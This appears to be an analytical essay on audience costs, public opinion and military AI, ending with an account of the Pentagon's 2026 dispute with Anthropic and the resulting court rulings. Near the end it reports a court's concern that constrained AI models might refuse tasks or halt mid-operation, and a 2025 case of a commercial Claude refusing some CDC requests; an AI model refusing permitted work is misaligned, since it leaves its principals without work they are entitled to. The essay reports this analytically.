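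Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval or votes a leader loses by making a public commitment and then breaking it. The term excludes losses that occur because voters dislike the policy itself. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons will object to a government that builds them even if it never promised not to, so the audience cost is only the extra loss from breaking a promise.

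### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

The idea that voters punish leaders who break their word comes from research on threats of war. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

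Suppose a leader has threatened to fight and the rival refuses to give way. If fighting is worth w and the audience cost is a, then backing down is worth −a, and the leader fights if w is greater than −a. Suppose w = −3. If a = 2, backing down is worth −2, so the leader backs down. If a = 4, backing down is worth −4, so the leader fights, because the threat has made backing down worse than war.

If the audience cost starts at 1 and rises by 1 each week, this leader will back down in the first two weeks and fight from the fourth. A rival who understands this has a reason to give way early. Fearon therefore expected democracies, whose voters can remove a leader, to back down less often than other states. Later scholars argue that some authoritarian leaders face similar costs. Fearon also suggested that democracies might ease the security dilemma between them, because each could signal its intentions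 more credibly. A believable pledge not to build a weapon would be one such signal.

### From threats to pledges

Fearon's model does not cover weapons programs, so this example is only an illustration. A government that has promised not to field autonomous weapons keeps its word if the audience cost of breaking it exceeds the value of the weapons, as when the audience cost is 4 and the weapons are worth 3. But voters can punish only violations they discover, so a 50 percent chance that the program stays secret lowers the expected audience cost to 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the government breaks the pledge. If a rival's progress raises the value of the weapons from 3 to 5, the government breaks the pledge even when discovery is certain.

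A pledge also binds leaders less than a threat does because it has to last longer. A crisis tests a threat within days or weeks, while the news covers little else and the leader who made the threat is still in office. A weapons program can outlast several governments, and voters may not blame a new leader for dropping a predecessor's promise. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, note that research on audience costs generally concerns threats made during a crisis, not commitments made well in advance.

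### What happens to a president who breaks a promise

Leaders tend to avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the largest audience costs should rarely appear in the historical record. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) avoids this problem with a survey experiment in which Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did, while in others the president threatened to intervene and then did not. The United States did not stop the invasion in any version, so any difference in approval had to come from the threat.

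*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that approval of the president in Tomz's experiment was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Of those asked why they disapproved, 72 percent said it was because the president had said one thing and done another. Tomz also varied the invader's motives, power and type of government, and the American interests at stake. The penalty appeared across a wide range of these conditions and was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

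Part of that penalty may have nothing to do with broken promises. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separate an inconsistency cost, for saying one thing and doing another, from a belligerence cost, for threatening force in the first place. They conclude that traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about consistency. If, hypothetically, half of the 16 points came from people who disliked the threat from the start, only 8 would be a penalty for inconsistency. A pledge not to build a weapon threatens nobody, so breaking it would bring an inconsistency cost but no belligerence cost, though voters' views of the weapon itself would also matter.

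The size of the penalty also depends on who supports the leader. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency will damage their country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about a reputation for belligerence. The voters who care most about whether a leader keeps a promise may therefore also be the most pleased to get the weapon.

Levy and colleagues came closest to testing a pledge of restraint. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and gave them a scenario like Tomz's, but in some versions the president promised to stay out of the conflict and then sent troops. In two of the six versions the president changed course after receiving new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with the change.

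| What the president said | What the president did | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

A president who broke a threat to send troops scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out as promised. A president who broke a promise to stay out scored 12 points lower than one who sent troops as threatened, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 points. No version had a president who sent troops without saying anything beforehand, so some of the 12-point gap may be credit for carrying out a threat rather than a penalty for breaking a promise.

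Citing new information removed the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint. Approval returned to 51 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 53 percent for a president who had kept a threat. A president who cited new information for abandoning a threat had higher approval than one who had never made the threat. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) had earlier tested this excuse and found the same pattern (39 percent approval against 33 percent), but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts of the excuse separately and found that either new intelligence or the experts' agreement alone softened the penalty.

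Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why people punish leaders less for breaking promises of restraint than for breaking threats. People were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who went to war after promising not to had learned something new. They may also have understood the promise to mean that the country would stay out for now. The threat specified the action that would trigger a response, so a breach was easy to recognize. A pledge that ruled out a specific act, such as letting a drone attack people without a person approving each target, would probably be harder to break than a general promise of responsible use.

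Researchers disagree about what voters are punishing. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports an experiment and argues that approval falls because the leader looks incompetent, and that earlier work overestimated audience costs. Levy and colleagues found that competence played a limited and uneven role, and that people worried more about whether other countries would believe future American promises. If competence matters most, a government that broke its pledge and produced a weapon that worked well might lose very little approval.

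Scholars have extended the theory from threats to international agreements, and experiments have given mixed results. The experiments by Tomz and by Levy and colleagues were about decisions to go to war, which are far more dramatic than approving a weapons program. A president who broke a pledge on autonomous weapons would therefore probably lose fewer than twelve points, unless the breach became a scandal.

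### Whether audience costs decide real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases that the theory should have explained easily, including the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France issued a clear ultimatum to Egypt. They found that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to bind themselves, and that the public cares more about a policy's results than about consistency. The public also cares about national honor whether or not a leader has made a threat. In these cases, no public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

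The historian Marc Trachtenberg was similarly skeptical. He examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*.

Defenders of the theory reply that we should not expect to see leaders punished, because leaders who fear the penalty will make only threats they can carry out. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes abandon their threats, and that historians can observe what happens next. They also doubt that survey results carry over to politics, because a survey draws people's attention to the broken threat, while news coverage may not.

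In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to settle the question with data on real disputes. They modeled leaders who anticipate audience costs over many crises, then estimated the costs that best fit the record. Their estimates cover 125 countries, according to a summary by AJPS, the journal that published the paper. A country with higher audience costs was more willing to start disputes, because it could count on standing firm and making its opponent back down. Yet higher audience costs led to more peace overall. This is a serious reply to the skeptics, but it depends on the model, because any other reason a country had for standing firm could look like an audience cost in the estimates.

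The historical evidence suggests that a pledge would matter most where voters already want it. Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs played a minor part in a few crises, when the public was already hawkish and had pressed the leader to make the threat. By analogy, a promise not to field autonomous weapons would be hardest to break in a country whose voters had demanded it. But those voters would object to the weapons even without a promise. The promise might still help them by giving opposition parties and journalists a simple accusation to make.

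### When keeping one's word means escalating

Audience costs push leaders to keep their word, even when that means going to war. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that backing down can hurt approval so much that a president prefers to fight a war the country will not win. The same pressure could discourage arms control. A leader who has promised "military AI dominance", as Hegseth did in January 2026, may look weak if they accept limits on military AI.

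The United States had long refused to say exactly how it would answer a chemical or biological attack, leaving open the possibility of a nuclear strike. In 2000, Scott Sagan warned that even such a vague threat could create a "commitment trap," in which a president might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed, to protect a reputation for keeping commitments.

A survey experiment with 1,001 Americans found little sign of this trap among the public. In the scenario, North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. A fictional president either announced this without a threat, warned that "all military options" were on the table, or threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with nuclear or conventional weapons.

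When the president used conventional weapons, approval was about the same after the vague threat as after no threat, but significantly lower after the explicit nuclear threat. People who had read the vague threat disapproved more of a nuclear response than of a conventional one. Neither threat made people more likely to want nuclear weapons used. In a small follow-up with 151 people, respondents considered a nuclear strike about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one, so people apparently understood what the vague threat implied but did not treat it as a promise.

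This is reassuring about voters, but a president who wrongly expected to be punished could still fall into the trap. In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) therefore treats leaders' expectations separately from citizens' attitudes.

Leaders can also use automation to commit themselves to a threat. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Programming a computer to launch can make the threat more believable, because the launch would no longer depend on a leader's choice. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) compares activating such a system to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The Soviet Union partly automated the launch decision with a system called Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the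 leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

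Among 800 members of the public, automating the threat raised the perceived chance of Russia carrying it out by about 12 percentage points, and the share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 11 to 20 percent. A second sample of about 1,060 people read a less starkly worded version. They also found the threat more believable when it was automated, but they were not significantly less willing to defy it. A sample of 117 members of Parliament put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, yet their support for defying Putin was 9 points lower when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

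These inconsistent results give governments only a limited incentive to automate. The threat was also easier to believe in the scenario than it would be in practice, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real adversary might suspect that Putin could still override it. Even so, the findings suggest an unusual motive for building military AI, since governments might want it partly because it removes human control.

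Such threats could also feed an arms race. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automated threats made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. Automated threats had no such effect compared with explicit threats under human control, so much of the reaction was probably to the explicit nuclear threat rather than to the automation.

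The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Voters in the three democracies could in principle punish a leader who broke that commitment, but the leader might hope to gain in a crisis from a threat that no human could call off.

### Ways around a pledge

A government that breaks its word can most easily avoid punishment by keeping the breach secret. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, argues that the penalty depends on what citizens can learn from the opposition, which has its own political motives, and from the media, which may be biased or mistaken. Both sources are less informative about a classified program, because legislators who have seen the details may have no right to disclose them and journalists depend on leaks.

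Vague wording can protect a government even when the program is public. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the poll question about "meaningful human judgment", that phrase arguably permits a drone that picks its own targets once an officer has approved the launch. Leaders have long been careful to word their threats vaguely too. Snyder and Borghard cite the Eisenhower administration's promise to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". The North Korea experiment suggests that such wording works, since respondents punished the president for retreating from an explicit threat but not from a vague one.

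A government can also claim that a rival cheated first. Circumstances do sometimes change, as when the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending Nicaragua fighter aircraft. But when the evidence is secret intelligence about another country's software, voters have almost no way to check it. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, new information and the support of military experts were enough to restore a president's approval, but nobody in the scenario disputed them. In real life, opposition parties might dispute the government's claim if they had seen the intelligence and did not want the weapon themselves.

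If a rival is accused of cheating, a government might see more value in the weapons and expect almost no punishment from voters for breaking its pledge. It might then break a pledge it would otherwise have kept because the expected punishment outweighed the value of the weapons. The pledge would therefore be weakest when the government is most tempted to race, which is the situation it was meant for.

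## Whether leaders follow public opinion on weapons

Leaders who never made a pledge may still hold back from a weapon because voters dislike it. In experiments, politicians, officers and officials tend to move toward public opinion when researchers tell them what it is. Public opinion has also influenced how much the United States spends on defense overall. There is far less evidence that it affects individual weapons programs, which few citizens know about.

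Political scientists call leaders responsive when they change their views or policies because public opinion differs from theirs or shifts. They disagree about how common this is. As *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* explains, some scholars find that American policy largely agrees with what citizens want, others find a weak link or suspect manipulation, and still others think the answer depends on the issue.

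Survey experiments on decision-makers can show whether public opinion changes leaders' views or merely matches them. Such experiments are rare because politicians and generals seldom have time for surveys. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, a review of research since the Cold War, found that only 8 of the articles it covered, or 3 percent, studied experts such as military policymakers or members of parliament.

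### How legislators and officers react

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested whether current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, respond to public opinion. In 2015 they invited 288 people, and 87 took part. According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, 43 percent of the participants had been ministers or deputy ministers.

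The legislators read that ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon and that some had escaped back across the border. The government was considering an attack on terrorist bases inside Lebanon, and the security establishment was divided. Some legislators read that the public strongly supported the attack, and the rest read that the public strongly opposed it. Both versions mentioned heavy media coverage, polls in which more than 75 percent of voters took the same side, street demonstrations, and letters to representatives.

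Legislators were more willing to attack when the public was in favor, and they expected a government that defied the public over a war to suffer serious political damage. Each group had only about 43 people, so the share backing the attack would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points between groups to be unlikely to result from chance. An effect that shows up in so small a sample is probably substantial, though it may be smaller than it appears.

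This is good evidence that public opinion can matter to people with experience of power. Three quarters of the participants had left parliament and all of them answered anonymously, so they had little to gain by pleasing voters. However, every legislator read about either strong support or strong opposition. Without a group that saw no polling, the experiment cannot show whether opposition held legislators back or support spurred them on, and only the first effect would help to restrain a weapons program.

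The scenario also made it unusually easy for legislators to follow public opinion. Experts disagreed about the attack, so a legislator could side with voters and still cite respectable military advice. Citizens were already marching and writing letters, which they have rarely done over military AI. A minister who sees a poll against autonomous weapons, but no protests or dissenting generals, has much less reason to follow public opinion.

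Voters can also influence policy by electing leaders who already agree with them. Tomz and colleagues tested this by asking citizens in Israel and the United States to judge invented parties or candidates with randomly varied features. Security policy affected people's choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than gender, race or experience. But the Israeli survey described security policy only as more or less hawkish. It also asked respondents which features the two parties shared before they chose, so they were unlikely to overlook security policy, though a busy voter might. The result suggests that voters can elect a more dovish government, but it provides little evidence about whether a party would lose votes over its position on one weapon.

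Other experiments produced similar results to the Israeli one. Chu and Recchia (2022) showed British members of Parliament real polling on their country's military presence in the South China Sea, and their views moved toward the public's. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that military officers were more wary of recommending force when the public opposed it, even though officers do not stand for election. Public opinion may therefore influence a president through military advice even if the president ignores the polls.

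The effect looks smaller on an issue that decision-makers already know well. *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?* (Peez and Bethke, 2023) reports a survey of 253 American foreign policy practitioners, conducted after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Among those who saw polls strongly favoring more sanctions on Russia, 76.3 percent supported more sanctions, compared with 68.0 percent of the others. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

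Peez and Bethke suggest that many practitioners already knew what the public thought, and that support was too high to rise much further. If so, officials who know little about public attitudes to military AI might respond more strongly to a poll. They might also dismiss it, because autonomous weapons are not in the news every day as sanctions on Russia were.

### Nuclear first use and retaliation

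The experiment closest to a decision about a particular kind of weapon concerns nuclear strikes. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy roles. They presented participants with three imaginary crises and varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* gives the results for each crisis.

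| Crisis | What participants judged | Effect of strong public support |
|---|---|---|
| Iran attacks with chemical weapons | Whether to use nuclear weapons first | More willing to endorse a strike, and more likely to expect their country to carry one out |
| North Korea attacks with nuclear weapons | Whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons | British officials were influenced; no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians |
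| India and Pakistan are in a nuclear conflict | Whether India's nuclear threats are credible | All groups found the threats more credible |

In Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, Sukin said that strategy and military doctrine may outweigh public opinion once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. That would explain why public opinion mattered less after a hypothetical North Korean nuclear attack. But many participants may have favored retaliation whatever the public thought, so a poll could have changed fewer minds. The groups may also have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

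If Sukin's explanation is right, politicians might also listen to voters about whether to be the first to use an autonomous weapon, then pay much less attention to them after an enemy had used one. The experiment did not test this, and an autonomous drone strike would be a far smaller shock than a nuclear attack.

Florian Eblenkamp, advocacy coordinator at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), criticized the study, and one of its co-authors replied. The exchange grew out of a discussion on social media and is presented in Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”*. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) discusses the research design, its interpretation, and what public debate means for restraint and the nuclear taboo, and argues that scholars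 and activists should keep a boundary between analysis and advocacy.

That boundary is worth keeping, but it doesn't settle how well a survey can predict a decision in a nuclear crisis. In a real one, a parliamentarian would hear from generals, lawyers and allies, and might have no time to consult a poll. The experiment shows that public opinion can enter officials' reasoning, which is more than skeptics had allowed, but not how much it would influence them alongside those other considerations.

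The findings also weaken the case that the public will restrain leaders, because public support for a strike can make officials more willing to order one. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found that a sample of military officers and strategists was significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the American public. In such a case, leaders who followed the public would become less restrained.

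Logan attributes the gap to most people rarely thinking about nuclear weapons and knowing little about them. Members of the public who knew more, or who cared more about the issue, were less likely to support nuclear use and so answered more like the officers. People who know more may differ in other ways too, so teaching everyone else about nuclear weapons might not have the same effect. Knowledge also might not make people more cautious about autonomous weapons, since someone who learned that a drone made few mistakes might become more willing to use it.

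### What leaders believe the public wants

In most of these experiments, the researchers told decision-makers what the public thought. In ordinary politics, leaders have to judge this for themselves, and people who work on foreign policy are bad at it. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Jordan Tama of American University, describes surveys of nearly 5,000 American foreign policy experts and more than 13,000 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The experts, who included people from government, Congress, think tanks and the media, thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

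Tama and co-authors compared the experts' estimates with actual public support on 24 questions. The average estimate was close on only one question, which asked about using force to protect the supply of oil. Across all the questions, the correlation between estimated and actual support was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Similar studies of domestic issues found correlations of 0.58 to 0.97. In a related experiment in 2018, the experts misjudged public opinion about a military intervention by more than ordinary Americans did.

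A mistaken belief that the public is opposed can restrain a government, just as real opposition can. Dauber (2001) argues that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993 because officials assumed the public would turn against the mission, although polls showed more willingness to stay than the White House expected. Sobel (2001) finds that fear of public opposition kept the first Bush administration from sending peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1992, when public support for sending them was fairly high.

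Officials might misjudge public opinion on autonomous weapons in either direction. An official who assumes the public is inward-looking may expect voters to oppose new weapons for foreign wars, but may also expect them to welcome machines that keep American soldiers at home. If officials judge opinion on these weapons as poorly as they do on other foreign policy questions, they would barely notice a modest rise in opposition unless campaigners, journalists or legislators pointed it out.

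### When the public follows its leaders

Opinion can also move toward policy when citizens take their cues from elites, as people who know little about a subject often do. If a respected general says that an autonomous drone follows the laws of war better than a tired soldier, some people will accept the claim without checking it.

Arms control seems especially open to such cues because it is technical. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* reports that Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf examined this in 2025 with a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, followed by an experiment on American and British respondents. They argue that most people know little about arms control and judge treaties by simple ideas, which experts and politicians can build on in their messages. Leaders can therefore move opinion in either direction.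 A president who wanted to reject limits on autonomous weapons could call them unverifiable, while one who wanted to accept them could say that they keep humans in charge.

Military officers may have the most influence. Jost and Kertzer found in *Armies and Influence* that the public defers more to officials and politicians with military backgrounds, even on non-military subjects. Commanders could therefore turn the public against a weapon they distrust because they cannot control it, or reassure people who would otherwise object to a weapon they want.

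However, citizens do not simply repeat what leaders tell them. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* cites a Gallup poll on Israeli military action that American leaders were united in supporting. Sixty-five percent of Republicans thought the action was justified, but only 31 percent of Democrats agreed, and 47 percent of Democrats called it unjustified. The political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff argue that people also take cues from their peers. Peace Research Center Prague reported that Russians' views on using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable while prominent figures called for strikes.

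Elite cues are therefore a reason to doubt that public opinion on military AI is independent of government, but that opinion can still act as a restraint. The cues matter most when elites agree. If officers, legislators and experts disagree in public, citizens can choose whom to believe, and each side has a reason to seek their support.

### The influence of insiders

Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that these disputes among insiders do much to determine democracies' decisions about war. Democratic leaders bargain with legislators, military leaders and senior officials, who can block a policy, withhold their support or complain to the press. By satisfying these insiders, leaders can often keep a decision away from the public. On this account, a president needs to worry about voters mainly when the bargain breaks down and an important insider objects publicly.

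The delay to Germany's armed drones fits this account well. Public unease held up the drones once the Social Democrats, whose votes the government needed, refused to approve them. Lin-Greenberg's finding about officers also fits, because it suggests that public opposition can change what insiders recommend. Citizens may therefore have more influence than Saunders' emphasis on insiders implies, but they exercise much of it through those insiders.

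Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences US Foreign Policy?*, tried to measure how much business leaders, labor leaders, experts and the general public each influenced American policymakers. They used surveys from three decades to compare each group's foreign policy views with those of policymakers. If policymakers' views followed business leaders' views more closely than the public's, after allowing for the other groups, Jacobs and Page took this as a sign that business had more influence.

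Internationally oriented business leaders had the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts, whom business may have influenced. Labor had a smaller effect, and the public had considerably less influence except under particular conditions. The pattern was similar for economic, diplomatic and defense issues.

This finding seriously challenges the premise that leaders change course because of public opinion, but the surveys may not fully separate persuasion from shared background. Policymakers, executives and experts often attend the same universities, read the same newspapers and move between the same jobs, so they may agree without one group persuading another. The study also measured what policymakers said they preferred, and a legislator who privately disagrees with voters may still vote as the public wants.

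### The defense budget as a thermostat

The best evidence that public opinion changes actual defense policy comes from spending. In 1980 Americans strongly favored a larger defense budget, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. Bartels (1991) compared House members' 1981 votes on Ronald Reagan's military buildup with how strongly their districts wanted more defense spending. Bartels estimated that public demand had added almost $17 billion, about 10 percent, to the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal year 1982.

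Hartley and Russett (1992) studied a longer period, 1965 to 1990, and found that changes in public opinion consistently affected changes in military spending. They also tested whether the government was manipulating opinion to suit its budget, and found no evidence that it was. That result counts against the strongest version of the argument from elite cues, at least for a question as simple as whether to spend more or less on defense.

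In these results, American public opinion influenced the Cold War arms race, but Soviet military spending and the gap between Soviet and American spending both mattered more.

Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model explains how opinion and spending can influence each other. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and turns it off when the room is warm enough. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Wlezien treats public demand for spending as the difference between what people want and what they have:

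R = P* − P

P* is the level of spending the public wants, P is the actual level, and R is the public's demand for more spending, or for less if R is negative. Pollsters can measure R by asking whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount. If politicians respond to this demand, spending rises in the next budget when R is positive and falls when it is negative.

Suppose the public wants to spend 110 and the government spends 100, so R is 10. If each budget closes half the gap, spending rises to 105 and then to 107.5, while R falls to 5 and then to 2.5. Polls would show falling demand for more defense spending, even though the public still wants to spend 110. Wlezien found that American defense budgets followed public preferences and that the preference for more spending weakened after budgets rose.

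Public opinion can slow a buildup that goes further than the public wants, but a frightening rival can make the public want more. If news of a Chinese weapon raised the desired level from 110 to 130, the same responsive government would spend faster. Wlezien accounted for this by using Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to measure how threatened they felt.

### From the total to a single program

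Public opinion can act as a thermostat on spending only if people know roughly how much is being spent. Politicians argue about the total defense budget every year, and newspapers report whether it went up or down. But few people could say what the Pentagon spends on autonomous weapons or whether the amount has changed since last year. If pollsters asked whether it was too high, many answers would reflect general feelings about AI or the military and might not change when the spending did.

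A smaller defense budget would not necessarily mean less military AI. In fiscal year 2020, a 1 percent cut to the Pentagon's budget would have saved about $7 billion, more than its estimated spending on AI research and development, and could have come entirely from other programs. A government under pressure to save money might even spend more on AI in the hope that machines would replace expensive crews and analysts. Voters who won cuts to the defense budget could therefore speed up the AI programs that worry them most.

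Legislators can sometimes single out a weapon by moving to remove its funding. This is harder when they object only to software inside a drone or command system they otherwise support. They would have to know which part of the program lets a machine choose targets, then persuade colleagues to pay attention to a technical item in an enormous bill.

None of these experiments or budget studies measures whether public opinion affects the procurement of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues leave it to future research to determine when policymakers and military organizations treat public opinion as a constraint. Researchers could start by telling randomly chosen legislators what their constituents think of a particular autonomous weapon, then tracking how those legislators vote on its funding. Even if the information clearly changed their votes, the study would not show whether the weapon and its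 funding were cut or moved to another program.

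## Pressure through companies and treaty campaigns

Citizens who cannot influence a weapons budget through their legislators can still pressure the companies that build military AI, or the governments in treaty talks that might limit it. In the United States, two companies have refused military AI work on ethical grounds, and the Pentagon replaced both. In Geneva, most governments, though not the United States or Russia, now support binding rules on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating them.

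### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project used AI to find people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. Google supplied some of the software without announcing it. When employees found out in early 2018, several thousand of the more than 80,000 signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and a few resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

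The Google employees who protested Maven objected to more than most citizens do. People still decided what to attack, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Americans surveyed in 2026 were fairly accepting of AI that finds targets for air strikes. Google listened to its employees because it needed their skills and they could easily find other jobs.

They had no such influence over the companies that took on the work. Palantir, a data analysis company that seeks military contracts, took over much of Maven and built it into a system that combines intelligence from many sources. By 2024, American forces were using Maven to help find targets in the Middle East. Changing contractors may have delayed the project somewhat but clearly did not stop it.

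Google also abandoned its restraint in 2025, when it removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons. A year later, the Pentagon expanded its work with Google and other companies while cutting ties with Anthropic, as the South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic's refusal came from its leaders rather than a staff revolt. The fullest official account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts that neither side disputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for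 foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

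On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

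Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It later had to amend its agreements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

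Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying "we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately", a step that Fortune (2026) called unprecedented.

### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The courts have reached opposite conclusions.

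On August 27 Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and struck down the designation under the first law, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Lin found that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

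On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that would not let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The judges worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. This worry can make sense even if Anthropic cannot access its models, because a cautious model might refuse a task on its own. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the military used a different version, which it could test beforehand, and Anthropic's two red lines were contract terms, not limits built into the software.

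On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

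Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would face little restraint. Lin wrote that the military is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could still refuse to buy from any company that sets conditions. A final defeat would matter more, because other companies would learn that refusing the Pentagon can also lose them business with its contractors. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars.

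### Public sympathy for Anthropic

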